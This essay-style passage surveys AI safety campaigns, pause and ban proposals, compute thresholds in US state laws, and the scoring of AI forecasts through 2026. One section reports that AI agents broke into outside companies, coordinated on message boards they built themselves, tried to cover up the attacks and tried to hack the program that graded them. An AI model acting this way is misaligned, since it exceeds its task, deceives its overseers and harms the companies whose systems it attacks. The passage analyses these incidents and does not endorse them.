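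Safety research also made AI more useful. In 2017 Paul Christiano, another guest at Puerto Rico, and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind asked people which of two short video clips showed better behaviour. A program learned from about 900 of these answers to make a simulated robot do a backflip. OpenAI later used a similar method to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. Bostrom had warned in 2014 that some work on controlling AI would also make it more capable, and that such work might do more harm than good by making advanced AI arrive sooner.

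The usual reply is that others would have built it anyway. Google's researchers invented the transformer, and Google had a fluent chatbot by 2020 but would not release it. Two of that chatbot's creators left and released their own, Character.AI, in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. In 2022 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues estimated that the training compute of leading models had doubled about every six months since around 2010, a trend that began before OpenAI existed. Safety campaigners who joined the laboratories could add that without them, people who cared less about the danger would have been in charge.

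Another reply is that people prepare for a danger only when they can see it, so starting dangerous research early gives society more time to react. Bostrom described this argument but did not endorse it. ChatGPT did prompt some preparation, by making it much harder for the EU to leave general-purpose models out of its AI Act. But a public warning gains time only if it slows developers more than it encourages them, and ChatGPT also brought a lot of new investment.

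Bostrom also argued in his book that the value of a discovery lies in how much sooner people have it than they otherwise would. By the same reasoning, the campaigners are responsible only for the months or years by which they brought powerful AI forward. Google's internal records could help to settle how many. The campaigners' effect was small if Google's plans to train much larger models predated GPT-3, or if its plans to release its chatbot predated ChatGPT, but larger if executives approved the money only after seeing OpenAI's results. It would also help to know how far companies unconnected to the safety movement had got with projects they started before GPT-3 appeared in May 2020. Later copies prove little, because OpenAI had already shown that the method worked.

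On present evidence, the campaigners probably made popular chatbots arrive a year or two earlier. An effect of ten years is hard to believe, given how close Google and Character.AI were to producing one. Even a small effect on the date would not absolve the campaigners, because in Bostrom's model every additional competitor makes the race more dangerous, and people who feared such a race helped found two of the leading competitors. To justify their founding, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to show that they increased other companies' caution more than their haste.

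## Public campaigns to pause or ban advanced AI

The quiet strategy of the 2010s needed time, and in 2022 many safety campaigners decided they had run out. That April, Yudkowsky published a post about "death with dignity" because he no longer expected humanity to survive AI. In December, Katja Grace of AI Impacts argued in "Let's think about slowing down AI" that her colleagues had dismissed a slowdown without examining it, even though societies had held back nuclear power and genetically modified food.

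ChatGPT and GPT-4 then changed minds outside the movement. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely. He told The New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2022 gave machines an even chance of outdoing people at every task by about 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date moved up to 2047.

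Earlier forecasts for advanced AI made recruitment look too slow, whereas legislators can act in a year or two if enough voters push them. Bostrom's fear that publicity would start a race also became a weaker reason to avoid public campaigns, because companies were already racing after ChatGPT.

### The six-month pause

On 29 March 2023, fifteen days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include every key company. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange the pause quickly. Laboratories were to use the time to write common safety rules that outside experts could audit.

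The Decoder reported that the letter's signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton. Gary Marcus also signed, a year after he wrote that deep learning was hitting a wall. The organisers had tried to include people like him. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), they assumed that general AI was possible and would come "sooner than many expected", but admitted that they might be wrong. They told readers who thought general AI was hype that existing systems could mislead users and help criminals. Within two days they counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signatories. Some early signatures were fake because the letter had leaked before anyone could check the names.

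No leading company announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but nobody outside the company could verify this. Musk registered a new AI company, xAI, the same month he signed the letter, and announced it publicly in July.

One critic of the letter now wants a slowdown himself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) maintains that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of the day could not act coherently on their own, deceive people to much effect or carry out cyberattacks. He compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His argument is good for laboratory research but weaker for government. The institute had conceded that the oversight it wanted would take much longer than six months,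 and hoped the pause would get it started. Given how long the EU's AI Act took, spring 2023 was hardly too early for a government to begin.

### One sentence about extinction

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, asked for much less. In a one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023, it said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists as signatories Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. None of those company heads had signed the pause letter. No leader from Meta signed the statement. On the web page for the *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers explain that people found such worries hard to voice, and that they wanted experts to see how many others shared them.

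The sentence gives no date, names no company and calls for no specific action, so an executive could sign it and still order a bigger data centre. Because it gives no date, a year of slow progress can't refute it. It probably helped make the subject respectable for governments. That November, 28 countries and the EU met at Bletchley Park in England and acknowledged that the most capable models might do catastrophic harm, and Britain set up a state institute to test them. ChatGPT's success would have pushed governments in that direction even without the statement.

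### PauseAI and ControlAI

Some people thought a one-sentence statement was far too little. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in spring 2023. Its volunteers demonstrate outside laboratories and summits and write to politicians. They want an international treaty that halts the training of the most powerful general systems until developers know how to make them safe and the public has democratic control over them. Unlike the six-month pause proposed in the letter, this one would have no fixed end date, so somebody would have to decide when the conditions had been met.

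"A Narrow Path", ControlAI's 2024 plan, proposed that governments ban superintelligence for 20 years and use the time to build the institutions and science needed to control it. The London-based group concentrates on legislators, briefing them one at a time and asking for their public support. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems, though the government had not yet introduced a bill. The Future of Life Institute, which had earlier called for a pause, also called for a prohibition on superintelligence in a 2025 statement.

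### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the fullest case for a ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller of September 2025. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers grow AI more than they design it. They adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, without knowing what the numbers mean.
2. A capable system grown this way will steer persistently towards certain outcomes, and these will differ from the ones its makers wanted. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for eating energy-rich food, and their descendants invented sweeteners without calories.
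3. A system far more intelligent than people would get its way, and would have uses for the resources that people need to live.
4. Nobody could correct such a system after it escaped, so the first attempt has to succeed.

They conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everybody will die.

The philosopher William MacAskill thought the comparison with evolution was weak because developers can test a model in many situations and retrain it, which evolution could not do. He also objected that Yudkowsky and Soares treat any flaw in a machine's goals as fatal and tacitly assume a sudden jump in ability. If ability grows gradually, developers can learn from each model before they build the next. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that practice on systems too weak to escape cannot prove that a method will work on one strong enough to do so. Both sides have a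 point, and no experiment can safely settle the matter. But line 2 also implies a prediction about ordinary models, which people can check.

Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty that puts all large collections of AI chips under international inspection. They suggest that nobody should be allowed to keep more than eight of the best chips of 2024 unmonitored. They would also outlaw publishing research that makes training more efficient, and they want governments to be willing to bomb a data centre that breaks the rules.

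### When a feared date passes

Yudkowsky and Soares decline to name a year. They point out that anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water, though nobody can trace each molecule. Other campaigners have given dates, which can pass without the predicted event happening.

How much a quiet period should count against a warning depends on what the warning led people to expect. Suppose someone gives a probability p to a theory of danger, and the theory implies a chance q of disaster by a certain date. Suppose also that there will be no disaster if the theory is false. If the date passes quietly, Bayes's rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, lowers the probability of the theory to

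p′ = p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

If someone starts out 80% confident in a theory that implies a 90% chance of disaster within five years, five quiet years should cut that confidence to 29%. If the theory implies only a 10% chance, confidence should fall to 78%. The cautious forecast loses less credibility, but it also gives less reason to act this year. Audiences tend to lose more confidence than this calculation warrants. Someone who hears "one chance in ten" and then sees nothing happen is likely to remember a false alarm, even though nothing happening was the most likely result.

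Warnings of extinction also have the disadvantage that nobody would be left to acknowledge they were right. Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan allowed for this in a 2017 bet by having Caplan pay first. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

Some insiders were nearly as specific in September 2026. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon left his research job at Anthropic with a warning that people in the industry sincerely believe AI could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team there, put the chance above 10% within ten years. If humanity survives those ten years, that will be only weak evidence against Hubinger's estimate. Amodei made a more testable prediction that month when he wrote that, in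 6 to 12 months, a swarm of rogue agents might be capable of taking over the whole internet. Readers can begin to check this in March 2027, though the words "capable of" make it harder to disprove.

Opponents sometimes declare safety campaigners' predictions false before the predicted date. After reports in November 2024 that larger training runs were yielding smaller gains, From the New World's *Progressive “Groups”, AI, and Diminishing Returns* accused the campaigners of "false prophecies" and claimed that their attempts at legislation depended on AI scaling forever. That judgement was premature, as Marcus's claim that AI was hitting a wall had been. In any case, the legislation assumed only that some future models would be dangerous.

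### Why the laws count operations

A law on dangerous models has to define which models it covers. Legislators chose training compute because a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas a model's abilities appear only afterwards and people dispute the tests. The Future of Life Institute had also called it "a good proxy" for power in 2023. For a large language model the number of operations is roughly

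C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the number of words and word fragments it is trained on. GPT-3 had 175 billion adjustable numbers and was trained on about 300 billion words and fragments, so its training took about 3 × 10²³ operations.

Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at around 2 × 10²⁵ operations. In December 2023, EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10²⁵, which covered GPT-4 and very little else. President Biden's executive order that October had used 10²⁶, more than any known model, because it was aimed at the next generation. Neither threshold marks the point where models become dangerous. In 2024, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. Sara Hooker, then at the AI company Cohere, warned the same year that the link between compute and risk was changing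 too fast for a fixed threshold to stay useful.

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut their models down and hire outside auditors every year. The state could have sued developers who broke these rules if their models then caused mass casualties or $500 million of damage. Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi opposed it.

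Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so a law covering the largest ones would give the public a false sense of security. His point about size has aged well, but it was a reason to find a better test for which models to cover. The veto left California without such a law for another year.

### Frontier models below the threshold

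On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports that some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI's abilities. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) thought the largest models, Mythos and Fable, were probably exceptions that had used more.

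The threshold aged because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. In December 2025 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, if a certain ability takes C₀ operations now, then after t years it takes

C(t) = C₀ / 6ᵗ

The table starts from a model exactly at the American threshold. Its last column shows how long training would take on the eight unmonitored chips that Yudkowsky and Soares would allow, if each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

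| Years later | Operations for the same ability | Time on eight chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | about 1,000 years |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | about 165 years |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | about 27 years |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | between 4 and 5 years |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10²² | about 9 months |

After three years, training a model that was once at the legal limit would take only about one and a half times as much computation as GPT-3 did. A limit on chips alone would therefore become a little less effective every year, which helps explain why Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to outlaw research on efficiency as well as large collections of chips.

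The lower rows are probably exaggerated. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, one technique makes training 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵ operations but only 1.1 times at 10²⁰. Someone with eight chips would therefore gain less than the leading laboratories.

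Even so, the disclosure is bad news for treaties that depend on monitoring large computing centres. The commenter backslashN feared that the day when dangerous models can be built without a monitored centre "is actually quite close", and another concluded that secret projects would be easier than the planners of a pause had assumed.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that a threshold of 10²⁶ on its own had left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules, IT之家 reports. Since June the company has recommended 10²⁵ instead. With a sixfold yearly gain, a limit ten times lower buys

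ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.3 years

or about 15 months. Any fixed number also has two jobs that pull it in opposite directions. To keep covering the same ability, it has to fall every year. To spare small companies, as legislators promised, it has to rise as computing gets cheaper.

Other measures also have flaws. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that laboratories agree on limits based on loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Laboratories would cross each limit only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In reply, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but warned that loss leaves out the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code.

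### California, New York and Illinois

Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect in January 2026. Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish their safety frameworks, and all developers covered by the law must report serious incidents within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers. It drops SB 1047's compulsory audits but keeps its training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, although a state department must review the law's definitions every year from 2027.

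New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53 but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

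Under SB 53, a company has duties only if it has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and its revenue then determines how heavy those duties are. The revenue test protects small firms, but it does not extend the law to efficient models trained below that threshold. Audits could help more if auditors examine how a company handles all its models. The yearly review is California's best safeguard against an outdated threshold, if legislators act on it.

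### The break-outs and resignations of 2026

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in late July 2026. A month later, outside investigators found that about 1,200 agents had taken part. The agents had used message boards they had built themselves to coordinate the attack and try to cover it up. Anthropic and Meta then reported that their own agents had broken into outside companies, four in Anthropic's case and one in Meta's. Futrelle reports that further incidents involving OpenAI's agents emerged in September. Nobody was hurt, and Amodei said the financial damage was minimal.

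Coxon resigned that September and accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives". Two more researchers, one from Anthropic and one from Google DeepMind, announced they were leaving for METR. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. On 8 October Bengio urged staff who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies, where safety campaigners in the 2010s had encouraged such people to work.

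The break-outs bear out the 2023 pause letter's warning that developers could not reliably predict or control what they were building. They also fit Bostrom's fear that competition would make companies careless. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal warnings months before the agents began hacking outside systems.

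The agents' behaviour partly supports Yudkowsky and Soares. As line 2 of their argument predicts, the agents worked persistently towards something their makers did not want. They attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. But a high grade is close to what training rewards, so this is weaker evidence for the alien goals the book describes.

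Line 4 has no support yet. The developers did get a chance to learn from a failure, and the agents left behind tens of thousands of messages recording what they had done. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, felt that the incident was "more than 50%" of the way to a full AI takeover, and doubted that the next warning would be as clear. Her worry about concealment is reasonable, but nobody can measure how close the incident came to a takeover. A full takeover would also require resisting people's attempts to switch the machines off, and these agents showed no superhuman intelligence. The incidents provide no evidence about whether a superintelligence would kill everyone.

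### What the campaigns had won by December 2026

The campaigners had not obtained a pause, a treaty or an American federal law, but heads of AI companies were using some of their language. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that on 12 September Amodei called for AI's abilities to improve more slowly, and that other industry leaders backed a slowdown. Amodei proposed that evaluators work inside each company with the same access as an employee, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states.

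On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump called "morally binding". It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards, but leaves enforcement to the companies themselves. Basu reports that Amodei described it as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished. The White House also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

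Amodei went further at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined a federal law with compulsory testing and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei also revealed Anthropic had delayed a training run. He still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first.

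Many safety campaigners think this is too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes for the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and plans for advanced AI. He expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He therefore wants AI research paused as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the offer of a deal is serious. If China refused, he would want research to resume as slowly as possible without losing the race. His disagreement with Amodei is fundamentally about how hard it is to make superintelligence safe. If a year or two of slowdown is enough, America might manage it alone.

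The campaigns deserve only part of the credit for these changes. Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind, faster progress and the Hugging Face break-in, and neither was a protest. The protests were also small. Irreplaceable, a group that climate, civil rights and union leaders launched in August, organised walkouts in 50 American cities and campuses on 20 October to demand a freeze on AI development. About two dozen people came to OpenAI's office in San Francisco, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). PauseAI drew about 1,000 people to a rally on 21 November, and a London march that Extinction Rebellion helped organise on 5 December drew hundreds, according to Mills's *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026). In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (2026), Gates blames a lack of money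 and argues that such groups need it within weeks because little time is left to slow AI.

The state laws are the firmest gains, because companies can abandon voluntary promises. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, and critics cited that decision in a November statement calling the company unsafe.

Lovely (2026), in *Freeze AI!*, takes hope from the campaign for a nuclear freeze. In 1980 the defence analyst Randall Forsberg proposed that America and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Two years later about a million people marched for the idea in New York. The superpowers never froze their arsenals, though in 1987 they agreed to scrap a whole class of missiles. Forsberg's demand was simple and applied equally to both sides. AI campaigners can copy those features, but an AI freeze is harder to check. Satellites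 could count missile silos, but a laboratory can make its next model much more capable without putting up a new building. An evaluator inside the laboratory might notice. Anthropic has given six METR staff that kind of access since October. It cannot veto their reports, although it can insist on narrow redactions.

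## How the forecasts of each side scored

Whether a freeze is worthwhile depends partly on how fast AI would improve without one. Campaigners and their critics had been guessing at this since 2012, and by the end of 2026 enough of the predicted dates had passed to compare the two sides' predictions. Many predictions were too vague to score. For example, "AI will soon be dangerous" and "deep learning is close to its limits" give no date or number.

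### Scoring one forecast

A forecast is easy to score if it gives a probability for an event that will clearly either have happened or not by a certain date. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

B = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

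In 2022 a nonprofit, the Forecasting Research Institute, asked two groups how likely AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. One group was superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. The other was experts on the subject. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that the superforecasters gave it 2.3% and the experts 8.6%. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, so the scores are

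superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.955

experts: (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.835

A coin toss would have scored far better than either the experts or the superforecasters. The two groups' scores were close, even though the experts had thought the event nearly four times as likely as the superforecasters did.

The reason for squaring the error is that it rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but announces p, the score she should expect is

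(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

A forecaster's expected Brier score is lowest, and therefore best, when she announces the probability she believes. A campaigner who believes there is a 10% chance of disaster but announces 50% to get attention raises her expected score from 0.09 to 0.25.

One result isn't enough to show who forecasts better. An event with a 2.3% chance happens about one time in 43, so the superforecasters might have judged the odds well and been unlucky.

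### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Olympiad question was one of 172 in a tournament about dangers that could kill a large part of humanity or all of it. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They wanted to know whether people who disagreed about humanity's chances could persuade each other, but neither group changed its views much over the four months.

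By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. Four of them concerned AI's scores on well-known tests, and the table shows Brier scores calculated from the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts | Superforecasters' score | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (school competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 0.86 | 0.56 |
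| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 0.82 | 0.58 |

Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts on climate technology had also expected faster change than the superforecasters did, but they were less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the experts had expected 600,000 and the superforecasters 320,000. Expecting little change is a good habit in most fields, but it made the superforecasters' AI forecasts much less accurate.

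Neither group's members beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than the individual forecasts, but still no better than the rule. This is partly because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't occur. The result still weakens claims to special insight into where AI is going, whether they come from sceptics or from people who predict rapid progress.

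### What AI researchers expected

Etzioni had treated AI researchers as the people to ask about superintelligence. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked them more specific questions, and 352 researchers predicted when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. She repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024.

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander graded researchers' 2016 forecasts in 2023 and found them "just right". Six milestones had come earlier than the median researcher expected and six had come later. The researchers had even named 2023 as the year when AI would write a good high-school history essay.

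That verdict came too early, because in 2023 the long-range forecasts could be checked only where AI had already reached the milestone. The researchers of 2016 expected AI to match the best competitors in the Putnam, an American university mathematics contest, in 2051, and to prove theorems worthy of a top journal in 2066. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's Putnam, on which the best human got 90. A year later AI had solved hundreds of open problems. The researchers were therefore about 26 and 40 years out. They had also expected AI to be unbeatable at the video game Angry Birds by 2020, but it still wasn't when Alexander checked. The equal number of early and late answers shows that the researchers had no overall bias at that point, but not that they knew which tasks were hard.

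The 2022 survey's forecasts were bad. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed and, by Alexander's grading, reached five milestones that the median researcher had put between four and ten years away. The researchers also thought a machine would be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although a program had already beaten champions in 2019. Alexander suspects that people asked about a hard but possible task pick a reasonable-sounding number of years, and give roughly the same number whenever they are asked. In the six years between the surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later. If he is right, the researchers surveyed in 2016 were partly lucky, because their usual answer happened to fit at the time.

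AI researchers' forecasts depended heavily on how the question was worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2047, but put the same chance for every occupation at 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close together. Only 7.6% of the researchers said they had thought a great deal about when such machines would come. They know how today's systems work, but forecasting is a different skill, as Grace and colleagues point out.

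The researchers were still underestimating AI's progress in mathematics in the December 2024 survey. Their median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054, but AI did so 21 months after the survey.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

People who worry about AI did rather better over a single year. At the end of 2024 the website AI Digest invited its readers to make forecasts for 2025, and 421 did. Most were fairly new to the field. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of this ending extremely badly above 10%, so the group is a fair stand-in for safety campaigners. Epoch AI reviewed the results.

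| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
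| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on most tests, but their forecast was too low by almost half for revenue and too high by a factor of three for public concern. The last error matters to campaigns because an organiser who expects public concern to rise soon may plan a protest that few people attend. The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high". OpenAI did raise it, so their Brier score on that question was 0.49.

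Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later. Two people can predict the same test scores for next year and still disagree about whether the tests measure progress towards a machine that could replace a worker.

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared a wider range of forecasts with 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts came somewhat closer but still expected it to be slower than it was. Todd had argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of general AI by 2030, and readers accused him of falling for hype, but he turned out to have been too cautious. He had predicted that the best model would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and the best score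 was 94% by September. He had also put the chance of AI solving a problem of Millennium Prize standing by the end of 2027 at 7%. AI did solve one, which gave that forecast a Brier score of about 0.86. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, whose forecast Gary Marcus had called "pure fantasy", was one of the few people to foresee the progress in mathematics.

Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a rate between the faster and slower ones. He also misread how test scores rise. A model that doubles its score from 2% to 4% seems to have barely improved, but the same pace would take it from 10% to 20%.

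His review usefully counters the complaint that AI is always overhyped, but it covers a period of unusually fast progress. A forecaster who always guesses high would score well in such a period but badly in a slow one.

### Biological anchors

The longest-range forecast from the safety side was also too slow in at least one important respect. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated when AI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her method, biological anchors, starts from how much computation a human brain performs and uses it to guess how many operations it would take to train a machine with similar abilities. The possible answers ranged enormously, from about 10²⁴ operations, roughly what one brain performs while a child grows up, to about 10⁴¹, for all the nervous systems in the history of evolution. Training becomes affordable in the first year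 t when

S(t) × H(t) × A(t) ≥ C

S is how many dollars someone will spend, H is how many operations a dollar buys, and A is how many times more efficient algorithms have become since 2020. C is the number of operations the training would have taken with 2020 algorithms.

Grace and colleagues give the method's median year as 2052. Nobody can score that date yet, but some of the assumptions behind it are easier to check. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, which is about a fourfold improvement over five years. At the sixfold yearly gain that Anson Ho and colleagues later estimated, the improvement would be 6⁵, or nearly 8,000-fold. Even if Ho's figure is much too high for most purposes, the forecast underestimated algorithmic progress. In 2022, Cotra moved her own median to 2040.

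Here a leading safety researcher probably erred by placing powerful AI too far in the future, though critics often accuse safety campaigners of exaggerating how close it is. A commenter on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, suspects that social pressure pushed such estimates later, but admits that this is very hard to test.

### Kokotajlo's scenarios

In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published "What 2026 Looks Like", an essay describing year by year how he expected AI to develop. More than a year before ChatGPT, he predicted a craze for chatbots, training runs that cost over $100 million, American limits on chip exports to China, and models that do better when they reason in steps. He expected AI to match human experts at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already beating most human players in 2022. He was most wrong about propaganda,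 which he thought would split the internet by 2026 into a few ideological territories policed by AI.

Kokotajlo's record is impressive, but it has no Brier score because he assigned no probabilities to the events. Readers have to judge for themselves how surprising each event was in 2021, and people who already know what happened tend to find it either obvious or astonishing.

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Alexander and others published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. This time they included many numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. They had expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario.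 They also disclosed that an error in their graph of time horizons had made progress look faster than their model implied.

If the story runs at a constant fraction r of its planned speed, an event it places m months after April 2025 will come after

m / r months

The end of 2027 is 32 months after publication, so at r = 0.65 superintelligence would arrive after 49 months, in about May 2029. By August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put r between 0.7 and 0.9. At 0.9 the date would be spring 2028. This arithmetic ignores any later slowdown or speed-up, but it shows that a miss of 10% or even 35% makes little difference to what a government would need to do.

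Kokotajlo has considerably changed his forecast for a related milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. His median was late 2029 at the start of 2026, mid-2028 by April (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026), and November 2027 by August. Lifland's median that August was January 2030, and he gave a one-in-ten chance that the milestone would come after October 2070. Quoting "AI 2027" as the group's settled forecast leaves out most of that range.

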